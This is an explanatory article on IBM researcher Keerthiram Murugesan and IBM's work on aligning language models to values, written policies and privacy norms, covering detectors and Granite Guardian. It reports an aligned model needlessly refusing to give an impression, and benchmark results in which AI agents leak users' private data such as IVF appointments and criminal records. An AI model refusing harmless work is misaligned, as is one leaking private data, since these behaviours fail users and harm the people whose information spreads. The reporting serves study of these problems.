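# Keerthiram Murugesan and IBM's work on aligning language models to values and policies

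## Murugesan's career and his part in IBM's alignment research

Keerthiram Murugesan is a research scientist at IBM Research who works on making language models, the systems behind chatbots, more reliable. Since 2024 he has co-written several papers on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as particular people, values or rules require. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines alignment more loosely, as bringing a model's outputs into line with human expectations. It treats alignment as a separate stage of development because training on large amounts of text does not achieve it alone.

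In their work on alignment, IBM's researchers have tried to let values and rules depend on the context in which a model works, built detectors that flag harmful or unsupported text, and developed training methods that change how a model behaves. Murugesan contributed to only some of this work. Most of it comes from groups, one of them with 35 people, so it matters which papers list him as an author.

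### From multitask learning to text games

Murugesan received his PhD in language technologies and machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2018. On his page in dblp, an online computer science bibliography, every paper from 2016 and 2017 lists the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Jaime Carbonell as a co-author. The papers are mainly about multitask learning, in which a system learns several related tasks together so that data for one can help with another. One applies the method to interactions between proteins across different diseases.

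By 2020 he was at IBM and working on text games. A text game is a small simulated world that a player sees only through written descriptions and changes only through written commands. Researchers use such games to study reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program (the "agent") tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the world wastes many moves learning basic facts by trial and error, such as that apples do not belong in dishwashers.

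In *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues tried to give agents commonsense knowledge from an outside source. They built a set of housekeeping games called TextWorld Commonsense and connected their agents to ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph that stores everyday facts as labelled links between things. For example, a link marked "AtLocation" runs from "apple" to "refrigerator".

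Their running example is a kitchen with a dishwasher, a fridge and a dining table. On the table are a dirty plate and a red apple, and the goal is to clean up. Putting the apple in the dishwasher is a legal move, and nothing in the description of the room rules it out. The agent handles the situation in four steps:

1. It extracts the noun phrases from the description, matches them to entries in ConceptNet and adds them to everything it has come across so far in the game.
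2. It fetches the links between those entries. In the version that worked best, it keeps only links between objects and the places that can hold them, here apple to refrigerator and plate to dishwasher.
3. A neural network converts the links into vectors (lists of numbers). For each available action, it weights them by their relevance to that action and to the game so far.
4. The agent joins three vectors for each action $i$, one for the game's history ($s$), one for the relevant knowledge ($g_i$) and one for the action itself ($a_i$). A small network turns the combined vector $[s; g_i; a_i]$ into a score, a function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the agent takes the most probable action.

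The agent earns a point whenever an object reaches a suitable place. It has to learn from those points how much weight to give the retrieved facts, because no rule in this design forces it to follow a link.

The apple is an easy case because a single link connects it to its correct place. In an appendix to the preprint, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) reported that only 12.2% of the games' correct object-and-place pairs match a single ConceptNet link. A cap belongs on a hat rack, but connecting the two takes three links, from "cap" to "head", from "head" to "hat" and from "hat" to "hat rack". About two thirds of the correct places lie within three links of their object, but fetching everything within that distance would also bring in a great deal of irrelevant material, which harms the agents' performance. *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*,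 an earlier paper by Murugesan, Atzeni, Shukla and colleagues (2020), had already reported agents being "overwhelmed with too much commonsense knowledge".

### What TextWorld Commonsense measured

The games use 190 basic objects, 56 pieces of furniture and containers, and eight types of room. To avoid giving ConceptNet an unfair advantage, the team took the objects from vocabulary pages for learners of English and assigned the correct places by hand. Ten people then judged whether placements were common sense. They said yes in 669 of 700 judgements of correct placements and in 47 of 300 judgements of decoys, which the team had chosen to look similar.

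An easy game has one object in one room. A medium game has two or three objects, and a hard game has six or seven spread over one or two rooms. The researchers counted the steps an agent needed, with a limit of 50, and the share of available points it earned. They also had 16 people play the same games. The table gives average steps, with the share of points in brackets. The last column is for medium games with objects not seen in training.

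| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard | Medium, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible steps | 2.00 | 3.60 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Humans | 2.12 | 5.33 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Agent with text only | 17.59 (0.86) | 37.99 (0.74) | 49.21 (0.54) | 43.70 (0.52) |
| Text and ConceptNet links | 14.18 (0.89) | 34.67 (0.78) | 48.45 (0.51) | 41.01 (0.56) |
| Text and hand-picked links | 13.70 (0.92) | 29.26 (0.88) | 46.43 (0.54) | 39.95 (0.71) |
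| Text and ConceptNet-trained word vectors | 11.79 (0.96) | 27.10 (0.85) | 44.22 (0.57) | 34.54 (0.80) |

Common sense helped, but the evidence for the graph itself is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On easy games, the links saved about three steps, but the agent's results had a standard deviation of more than six steps across runs. On hard games, the agent with links earned slightly fewer points than the one without. For the last row, the team changed only the agent's word vectors, replacing them with a set that other researchers had trained partly on ConceptNet. On familiar objects, this simpler change beat the retrieved links at every level of difficulty.

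Agents did better on medium-difficulty games with hand-picked links than with automatic ones, which suggests that choosing the relevant facts was a large part of the problem. Humans did far better than every agent. That gap reflects the language models of the time. The comparison used BERT and GPT-2, from 2018 and 2019, which are tiny by present standards. IBM's *TextWorld Commonsense (TWC)* code has been archived and read-only since July 2024.

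Murugesan returned to knowledge graphs with the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which the university and the company jointly founded. From mid-2024 he worked with Yanfang Ye and Nuno Moniz of Notre Dame on hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. The lab's *Collaborative Projects* page describes two approaches: tying a model's answers to an external knowledge graph, and tracing which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output. One result was a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a person's medical data to judge if a food is healthy for them. The project ended in December 2025, according to the lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report*.

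### Thinking fast and slow

A second line of work, with Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, borrows the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The group applied this distinction to machines in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, a preprint that dblp lists under 2020. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system that recommends decisions to a person and times each recommendation to prompt a quick reaction, careful thought, or metacognition (reflection on one's own thinking). The values at stake in the decision determine which of these the system aims for. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) extended an existing design of this kind, SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI"), to language models. The resulting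 system uses a metacognitive component to coordinate a fast language model with a slower, more powerful reasoning model. In tests on debugging code and on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, it matched or beat the reasoning model working alone, in much less time. Murugesan is a co-author of all three papers and the first author of none.

### Two meanings of "policy", and some other terms

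"Policy" has two meanings in this field. A *written policy* is a rule in words, such as a law or a company's code of conduct. *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a company that wants its internal chatbot to follow its business conduct guidelines. A *model policy* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs for each input. In the kitchen game, the input is the description of the room and what has happened so far, and the policy might give a probability of 0.8 to putting the apple in the fridge and 0.05 to putting it in the dishwasher (the numbers are made up). A chatbot's model policy works the same way, but its outputs are pieces of text instead of household chores. A model policy comes out of training. To align a model to a written policy, developers have to change the model policy until outputs that break the rule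 become unlikely.

The usual way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on chosen examples. People can write the examples, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model write them and call the result synthetic data. In Murugesan's text-game work, *STARLING* (Basavatia, Murugesan and Ratnakar, 2024) similarly used the language model GPT-3 to help generate 100 practice games for agents. Developers can also train with a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. The scores guide training roughly as points do in a game.

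Gruppi, Dan and colleagues (2025), including Murugesan, found in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* that unsuitable fine-tuning on text games shifted how a language model represented the meanings of words. This affected its performance on tasks similar to those it had trained on. They called the problem semantic degeneration.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. A detector is a separate model that labels a prompt or response as carrying a given risk, such as profanity or social bias. When a running system uses a detector to block or flag text, the detector serves as a guardrail. Some detectors are for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and the model uses them to answer a question. These detectors check whether the documents support the answer.

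### Which alignment papers are his

Murugesan is listed as an author on five papers relevant to IBM's three ideas. The table is based on dblp records and gives the published version where dblp lists one.

| Paper | Version | Number of authors | His position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* | Preprint, March 2024 | 35 | Alphabetical order |
| *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* | EMNLP 2024 | 4 | Third |
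| *Granite Guardian* | NAACL 2025, industry track | 22 | Seventh |
| *Protecting Users From Themselves* | Findings of ACL 2025 | 7 | Fourth |
| *Patching LLM Like Software* | Preprint, November 2025 | 6 | Second |

The first of these describes IBM's early collection of detectors, and *Granite Guardian* describes a later family of detector models. Neither author list shows what Murugesan did. The detectors paper lists its authors alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate his role. The December 2024 preprint of *Granite Guardian* had 23 authors, one more than the later version.

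His share is likely to be larger in the two papers on changing a model's behaviour, if only because fewer people worked on them. Both also grew out of earlier collaborations. The paper on training with written feedback has four authors, including Mrinmaya Sachan, who had worked on TextWorld Commonsense. The lead author of the patching paper, Huzaifa Arif, had written two other papers with Murugesan that dblp lists for 2025, one on data leaks from neural networks. The remaining paper in the table is about keeping users from giving a chatbot more information than it needs.

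Murugesan's colleagues wrote the IBM papers that deal most directly with values and written rules. *Alignment Studio*, IBM's best-developed proposal for aligning a model to written policies, appeared in the same month as the detectors paper. Ten of its 19 authors also signed the detectors paper, but Murugesan is not one of the 19. The dblp bibliography does not list him as an author of "Value Alignment from Unstructured Text" or of IBM's paper on contextual moral values. The first of those is also missing from his page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing.

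### His aims in his own words

On his homepage, Murugesan describes his research as "building reliable models and agents capable of adapting to changes and uncertainties". He lists three current interests: trustworthy models, with an emphasis on reducing the risks of language models; systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning in the fast-and-slow style; and reasoning and planning. The word "alignment" does not appear on the page. Of the five papers he selects, two are about text games, one is about fast and slow thinking, one is about planning, and one, *Granite Guardian*, is about safeguards.

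The biography on IBM Research's *Keerthiram Murugesan* page describes the same interests in nearly the same words. IBM adds that he has written more than 50 papers and that his contributions have gone into products used by several corporate clients. It also says he "collaborates with government offices on policies related to the trustworthiness of foundational models". These are written policies, but IBM doesn't name them or the offices, and the homepage doesn't mention this work.

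Very little else is available in his own words. Searches turn up no talks or interviews, and his homepage is a few sentences long. The arguments about values and safety in his co-written papers are therefore positions of the groups that wrote them, and no public statement from him shows which ones he holds most strongly or where he disagrees.

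## Values and rules that depend on context: Alignment Studio and contextual privacy

Murugesan's colleagues at IBM have made the company's fullest argument for letting values depend on context. His own papers on the subject cover only privacy norms.

### The argument for Alignment Studio

Achintalwar and colleagues proposed Alignment Studio, a set of tools for aligning a language model to a written policy. Their argument runs as follows:

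1. The companies that build models align them to prevent common harms, such as hate, profanity and toxicity, for which benchmarks already exist.
2. Each industry, country, culture and use has requirements of its own that no common list contains. Some items on the common list are also wrong for particular uses.
3. Therefore the people who deploy a model should be able to align it further, to their own rules.

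The group acknowledges that the conclusion holds only if the model is open, so that outsiders can train it, and an application's developer can afford the training.

The second premise is hard to dispute. A grocer's chatbot may need to avoid mentioning poisonous foods, and a bank's may need to avoid naming competitors' products. A medical application shouldn't treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a system that handles complaints has to keep working when customers swear.

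The grocer's case is easy because the grocer, its customers and the model's provider all want the same thing. A harder example is a law in China that, by the group's account, requires all generated content to reflect core socialist values. They list it next to the grocer's rule as a valid requirement in its context. In a footnote, they add that they may not agree with aligning a model to every example, and that this is the point, because their "personal values are not universal" and they shouldn't impose them on the communities that use a model.

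That remark doesn't fully support the argument. Even if IBM's researchers shouldn't impose their values on a community, it doesn't follow that a government or an employer may impose its own. The group hopes for a model that is true to the values of both the deployer and the end users, but the two may disagree about a rule on political content, and the deployer does the training. Alignment Studio starts from a document that an organisation has already debated and adopted, so the question of the rule's legitimacy arises before anyone uses the tool. The article sets no limit on what a deployer may change.

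The group's argument about visibility is better. They quote the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that governing people through trade-offs hidden inside a model, without direct control over those trade-offs, is illegitimate on its face. A written rule and a record of how developers trained a model to follow it at least give critics something to inspect, whether the rule is the Chinese one or the grocer's.

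### From a conduct document to a trained model

The article's running example is a chatbot that answers IBM employees' general questions while following the company's Business Conduct Guidelines. The guidelines fill 46 pages, or about 11,500 words, and contain 306 policies. Training on the raw text would teach a model the vocabulary, but the group found that the text provided too little signal for the model to learn the policies.

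The first component, Framers, therefore turns the document into training examples. It starts with the guidelines' questions and answers, their paragraphs with topic headings, and the call-out boxes that describe a situation. These cover only summarising and answering questions, so the team prompted other language models to write more varied examples. The team generated 100,000 of these, discarded malformed ones, set a small share aside for testing, and trained on the remaining examples, about 76,000.

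Framers also produces short scenarios that comply with a policy, violate it, or lack the information needed to decide. In one, a friend asks an employee named Asha about a confidential deal, and she politely declines to answer. People write a few scenarios, and a model writes the rest.

Some rules depend on facts that the document leaves out. To apply the rule that an employee may not work for a competitor, for example, the model needs information about which companies compete with IBM. The design takes such facts from public knowledge graphs, including ConceptNet, which Murugesan had used in his work on text games. The terms and relations in the graph also serve as a checklist for the training data, since each should appear in at least one example.

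The second component, Instructors, trains the model. It can fine-tune on the examples directly. It can also train a separate reward model for each value and weight the rewards by importance, which matters when two rules conflict. Developers can state the weights themselves or have the system infer them from the context.

The third component, Auditors, tests the result on a small set of chosen cases and then by red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. The testers put the same prompt to two versions of the model, one aligned to the guidelines and one not. There are four possible outcomes:

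| Version without the guidelines | Version aligned to the guidelines | What developers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Good answer | The prompt was too easy to need special training |
| Better answer | Worse answer | Conflicting values or poor examples may have made the model less helpful |
| Breaks the policy | Follows the policy | The training worked where it was needed |
| Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy | The model needs more or better examples |

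The team tried this on a model from Granite, IBM's own family of language models. In one prompt, an employee asks what insider information about IBM's new venture fund they can send to their brother, who has an AI startup. The unaligned version defined inside information but didn't answer the question. The aligned version began with "None", explained that the ban covers family members, and suggested asking IBM's lawyers any further questions. The team judged this answer correct but wanted it to include more detail from the policy.

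Achintalwar and colleagues give only a few such sample answers and no aggregate score, so readers can't tell how many prompts fell into each row of the table or how often the training made answers worse. The team trained the demonstration model only by fine-tuning it on examples, so they did not test the weighted rewards for conflicting rules.

### Learning values from a whole document

Six of the same researchers published test scores later that year. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) wanted to align a model to any document without people first extracting a list of principles from it. They tested the method on the conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic had also used the declaration for its "constitutional" training method, but people had turned it into principles by hand.

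A larger "teacher" model, Mixtral-8x7B, processes the document one passage at a time and generates two sets of examples. The first contains questions with answers based on the passage, and the second pairs each question with a faithful answer and an unfaithful one. For the conduct guidelines, it generated about 123,000 examples for the first set and 164,000 for the second.

A smaller model, Mistral-7B, then trains in two stages. It first learns to reproduce the answers in the first set. The second stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ with faithful answer $y_w$ and unfaithful answer $y_l$, training reduces the quantity

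$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model policy during training, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the model policy at the end of the first stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant set to 0.1. The quantity falls as the faithful answer becomes more likely than it was after the first stage, and as the unfaithful one becomes less likely.

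The team compared five versions of the model. The table shows how often each version beat the others in head-to-head comparisons judged by another language model. "Retrieval" means the model received a relevant passage from the document with each question.

| Training | Retrieval | Conduct guidelines | Human rights declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | Yes | 0.524 | 0.497 |
| First stage | Yes | 0.389 | 0.492 |
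| Both stages | Yes | 0.390 | 0.478 |
| First stage | No | 0.603 | 0.649 |
| Both stages | No | 0.615 | 0.640 |

Almost all of the gain came from the first stage. The second stage raised the win rate by about 0.01 for one document and lowered it by about 0.01 for the other, changes smaller than the reported margins of 0.06 or more. Retrieval made the trained models worse even when it supplied the right passage. Padhi and colleagues suspect that what the models had memorised conflicted with the retrieved text, but they did not test this. If they are right, retrieval may also have hurt the trained model in the Alignment Studio demonstration, which used retrieval with both versions of the model.

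The teacher model wrote the training data, the test questions and the reference answers, and the team considered a study with human judges infeasible. The scores therefore measure how well a small model learned a larger model's interpretation of a document, not whether that interpretation was correct. One sample answer gives some reason to doubt that the training conveyed only the document's values. When asked for an impression of Donald Trump, the original model gave one, but the version trained on the declaration of human rights said it was unable to do impressions, which the declaration does not call for.

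### One agent for each moral value

Values can conflict even when everyone accepts them. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), Dognin, Rios and colleagues, also at IBM, give the example of a company deciding whether to automate a factory, which would raise efficiency but might put employees out of work. They proposed training a separate model for each value and combining the models' answers to suit the user.

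They used five values from a dataset of moral judgements: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each value, a classifier estimates the probability that an answer respects it, and that probability is the reward for training one "moral agent". Each user has a moral profile, a list of weights $c$ for how strongly they hold each value. The best answer for that user has the highest weighted sum $r^T c$, where $r$ is the list of the answer's rewards.

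Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on care and 0.4 on authority, and another scores 0.5 on care and 0.9 on authority (the numbers are made up). A user who weights care at 0.8 and authority at 0.2 should get the first answer, because its weighted score is 0.80 and the second's is 0.58. With the weights reversed, the second answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.50.

Another language model produces the system's final answer from the five agents' answers and the user's profile, without calculating this sum. It learns from examples to produce the answer in the dataset. Training moved the individual agents towards their values. For example, the probability that the care agent's answers respected care rose from 74.7% to 96.7%, but the classifier that measured this also supplied the training rewards. The combined system scored highest on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a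 reference answer. This is a poor test of values, because "you should report him" and "you should not report him" share nearly all their words.

The results of a successor to this system depend heavily on the measure used. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026), whose co-author Bouneffouf, of IBM, also worked on the earlier system, splits the agents' answers into single moral claims, ranks pairs of claims by how well they fit the five values, and writes the final answer from the top pair. The new method scored 0.910 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning, against 0.875 for the best version of the earlier one. But when the team picked a pair of claims at random instead of ranking them, the score was still 0.883. This version beat the earlier system without weighing any values, probably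 because the new answers were short, like the reference answers. Wu and colleagues call human evaluation essential.

### Who sets the weights

Each of these systems needs someone or something to decide which value takes priority. In Alignment Studio, the developer can decide. Dognin and colleagues' system takes the weights from the user's profile, which fits the idea of serving the user but would give a person who cares little about fairness answers that also give it little weight. Wu and colleagues calculate their weights from how much the five scoring systems differ from one another, so no person chooses them. It's hard to see why a value should count for more because its scores are distributed unusually.

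Averaging everyone's preferences is not a neutral solution. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that it obscures legitimate differences between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) adds experimental support, finding that the resulting model changed with the choice of raters, the rating scale and the way of handling disagreement.

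Weights that vary with context can also lead a system to choose action B when every moral theory it combines prefers action A. Szabo and Modgil (2026) show this in *Accounting for Context*, where context includes factors such as how well an agent can predict the results of its actions. They trace the reversal to a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose one theory scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.8, and another scores them at 0.3 and 0.2. If the context gives the first theory a weight of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the second theory gets the rest, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.74. A developer who uses context-dependent weights may therefore have to defend a choice that every theory in the system ranks second.

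An organisation can't assume that an unmodified model will fit its values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models make decisions on behalf of different organisations and found that they vary widely in whose values they fit by default. This variation was unrelated to price or general benchmark scores. Spelling out an organisation's knowledge helped the models that fitted badly. This supports Alignment Studio's method, but the paper also raises the question of whether a closer fit is desirable when the organisation's values are contested.

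### Murugesan's work on contextual privacy

The papers that Murugesan co-wrote on context start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting, not that everything stays secret. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on which it is shared.

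Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Users From Themselves*, applied the theory to people who tell chatbots more than they need to. Because the norms of each social setting are hard to establish and change over time, the group replaced them with one rule, that users should share only what the chatbot needs to answer. A prompt is "contextually private" if it contains no sensitive detail that the task doesn't require. This rule makes the theory usable, but the result depends much less on context. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises research on private prompting in general for moving towards a single framework for all settings.

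The tool runs on the user's computer, where a small language model identifies the subject and purpose of the prompt, sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and rewrites the prompt without the non-essential ones. The user can accept the new version, edit it or go back to the original. In the group's main example, Jane, a single parent of two with newly diagnosed diabetes, asks about affordable treatment. The tool keeps the mention of diabetes and drops her name, her children and the word "affordable". But price was part of her question, so she gets a less useful answer unless she puts the word back.

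The group used a large model to check 11,305 real prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for oversharing. The model flagged clear violations in 2,849 of them, about 25%. The group also tested three small models as rewriters. A large model scored their rewrites at 0.80 to 0.86 for privacy and 0.83 to 0.86 for keeping the prompt useful. On 20 prompts, the tool did no better on privacy than Presidio, a Microsoft program that removes names, email addresses and similar details by matching patterns, but it preserved usefulness better, scoring 1.0 to Presidio's 0.89.

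The automatic scores call for some caution. When a man asked for a Valentine's poem for his wife Gili, the rewritten prompt asked for a poem for Gili, yet it received a perfect privacy score on a measure based on BERTScore. The group also asked 24 people to compare original and rewritten prompts, and reported that 76.2% preferred the rewritten ones. That percentage and the others from the survey are possible with 21 respondents (76.2% is 16 of 21) but not with 24. Either way, the sample is small, and the tests covered only single prompts in English.

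### Assistants that read the user's files

In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), including six of the seven original authors, extended the earlier work to assistants with access to a user's calendar and inbox. Such an assistant can find out much more than a chatbot, which gets only what the user types. The benchmark has 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma. In one, she asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. While looking up her meetings and her manager's address, the assistant also retrieves fertility appointments and emails about IVF.

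The group checks each task at four points: Emma's instruction, the assistant's requests to her applications, the data the applications return, and the final message. Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the final message leaked private information in 24% to 40% of scenarios. Counting all four points, the group found a violation in 82% to 94% of scenarios.

Most of the violations in the second range came from Emma's own instructions, which the benchmark's designers wrote, or from applications that returned more than the task required, so the models didn't necessarily misbehave that often. The figure also depends on the judge. For GPT-5, a language model acting as judge found violations in 82% of scenarios, while a keyword search found them in 53%. People could also disagree about what counts as a violation. Someone who has given an assistant access to her calendar might not consider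 it a violation when the assistant reads it.

In October 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the University of Chicago, Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, published a larger benchmark with a similar name, AgentCIScope. It has 936 tasks in 11 applications and tests 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. It counts a leak only when protected information reaches someone who shouldn't have it, so its results correspond to the lower of the two AgentSCOPE ranges.

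Leak rates ran from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All 12 combinations of model and software completed more than 93% of the tasks, so agents with similar completion rates leaked at very different rates. The software also made a difference, as Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent program. These rates are far above what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a separate test agent had already leaked and worded the instructions to encourage leaks. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on job candidates in the "source wording", and the assistant passes a candidate's old criminal record to the hiring manager.

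Guo and colleagues were more careful than the IBM group about whose norms to apply. They protected a detail only if a privacy law covered it and a language model objected to its disclosure in all three assigned roles: a person who guards privacy strictly, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who rarely worries. This should remove most contested cases, though the model only simulates these people. In a check of 50 tasks, human review confirmed 94.3% of the protected labels. In one disagreement, the reviewer thought hotel staff could reasonably know a guest's personal preferences. Personal preferences were among the details that agents leaked most, at 84.7% on average, compared with 17.1% for credit card information. Some of the leaks the benchmark counts may therefore be disclosures that guests would welcome.

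## Detecting harmful and ungrounded text: IBM's detectors and Granite Guardian

A company that can't retrain its model can still check the model's inputs and outputs. IBM's detectors mainly check for harmful text and for ungrounded answers, meaning answers that aren't supported by the documents supplied with the question.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a document about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. According to the document, Jonas Mekas first showed the film on July 16, 1964, but the answer puts the screening on December 24, 1922, which is Mekas's date of birth. That answer is harmless but ungrounded. If a manager asks for advice on hiring a receptionist, and the system fetches an old staff manual that warns against people with facial scars, an answer that repeats the warning as advice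 is grounded but harmful. Detecting the first error requires comparing the answer with the document, while detecting the second requires a definition of harm, which someone has to write.

### Murugesan's earlier work on factual errors

Murugesan worked on ungrounded text before IBM published its detectors. He co-wrote *X-FACTOR* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2022), which studies models that add unsupported claims when summarising news articles. The problem came partly from the training data. The group used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and earlier researchers had found unsupported claims in more than 70% of those summaries.

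One of the group's remedies was to score the training summaries for factual consistency and discard those that scored low. When they did this with a measure called SummaC, two other automatic measures of factual accuracy gave conflicting results. The trained model's score rose from 19.3 to 30.6 on FactGraph but fell from 75.9 to 69.7 on ANLI.

The following year, in *MISMATCH*, Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) sorted such errors into 13 types, each a way in which a generated text can depart from a reference text. If Martha eats four apples in the reference and six in the generated text, the error is numerical. If the reference mentions only that Jack and Jane are friends, and the generated text adds that Jack plays football, the error is "out of reference", the type closest to ungroundedness.

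The team created about 200,000 training and validation examples by using a program to insert errors into text, for instance by swapping names. Their model identified the type of error in 98% of the artificial examples it hadn't seen. They then trained it further to predict how people would rate texts in seven tasks, such as translation and summarising. This was evidently much harder, since in six of the seven tasks its predictions had a rank correlation with the human ratings of only 0.40 to 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

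### The 2024 detectors

*Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) cites both papers in its definition of "unfaithfulness", or ungroundedness, which is the target of one of its ten detectors. The others cover problems such as open hatred, stigma and machine-written text.

The group gives several reasons for building small, separate models. Many developers can't add safeguards to a language model itself, because training costs too much or because they can only reach the model through its provider's interface. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards a model already has, but it doesn't affect a separate detector. A small detector takes little computing power to run. Some of IBM's have around 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with billions in a language model. The group also knows exactly which data it trained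 each detector on. IBM used one detector to remove hateful text from Granite's training data and put three on an experimental internal site with more than 25,000 users. Detectors can also supply a signal for training other models.

The group measured the groundedness detector by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen ungrounded response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen grounded one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. IBM's detector averaged 0.822 (82.2 on the paper's scale) across nine datasets, compared with 0.815 for a model with 11 billion parameters.

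The larger model did better on five of the nine datasets. Without DialFact, a dataset of conversational claims on which the detector was 0.115 ahead, the larger model would also have had the higher average. Still, the detector performed about as well despite being far smaller. It needed both kinds of training data to do so, averaging 0.776 with only existing human-labelled data and 0.748 with only synthetic data.

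### A detector that flagged too much

The detector for implicit hate, which is hate expressed without slurs or open abuse, raised many false alarms. It flagged 85% of about 5,000 texts that the team treated as harmless. The paper describes these texts as resembling news headlines, but they come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. Some of those groups discussed politics and religion, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

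The team retrained the detector with harmless texts from the same collection, and false alarms fell to 5%. They caution that the detector may just have adapted to that collection. A version trained on this collection and three others still flagged 32% of the harmless texts, which is another reason for caution. Averaging five detectors and raising the threshold for a flag lowered the rate to 10% without retraining on such texts.

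They also let the detector abstain. Using held-out examples, they set a cut-off so that the labels treated as plausible include the true one about 90% of the time. If both "hate" and "not hate" remain plausible, the detector gives no verdict. On a standard test set for implicit hate, it abstained on 38% of the texts, which would still have to be handled some other way. Its accuracy was 85% on the rest, compared with 77% on the full set, but the share of hateful texts it caught fell from 68% to 66%. The test texts came from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't show that abstaining would have prevented the false alarms on unfamiliar text.

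### Who decides what counts as harm

Better training can't settle disagreements about what counts as harm. In the detectors paper, Achintalwar and colleagues draw on the social sciences to argue that every category promotes one point of view and silences another. Developers choose which view to promote when they define a harm and label the training data, and users see only the resulting label.

Their main example is stigma. A trait carries a stigma only where some social group considers it undesirable, so a sentence may stigmatise people in one setting and not in another. One of the synthetic training sentences is "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." An annotator has to decide whether it expresses stigma without knowing who "us" refers to or why anyone would say it. If IBM then puts the detector into a commercial product, the annotator's guess affects conversations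 in settings the annotator didn't consider.

This is convincing for stigma but much less so for groundedness, since people with opposite politics can agree that a document doesn't contain a date. It also isn't a reason to do without harm detectors, because a chatbot without one still follows its trainers' view of what is acceptable. The group recommends building detectors for particular communities and settings, recruiting annotators from different backgrounds, and recording their disagreements.

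### How Granite Guardian works

IBM released the first Granite Guardian models in October 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* page, and published the paper that December. Each model can check for any of ten risks, which the earlier collection would have split among separate detectors. IBM made the two main versions, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, by fine-tuning its Granite 3.0 language models.

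| Risk | What the model checks |
|---|---|
| General harm, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence | A prompt or a response |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) | A prompt |
| Context relevance | Whether the fetched documents bear on the question |
| Groundedness | Whether the documents support the response |
| Answer relevance | Whether the response addresses the question |

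An accurate response can still fail the last check. For example, a model might be asked which month a sports league's season originally began and reply that it now begins in February.

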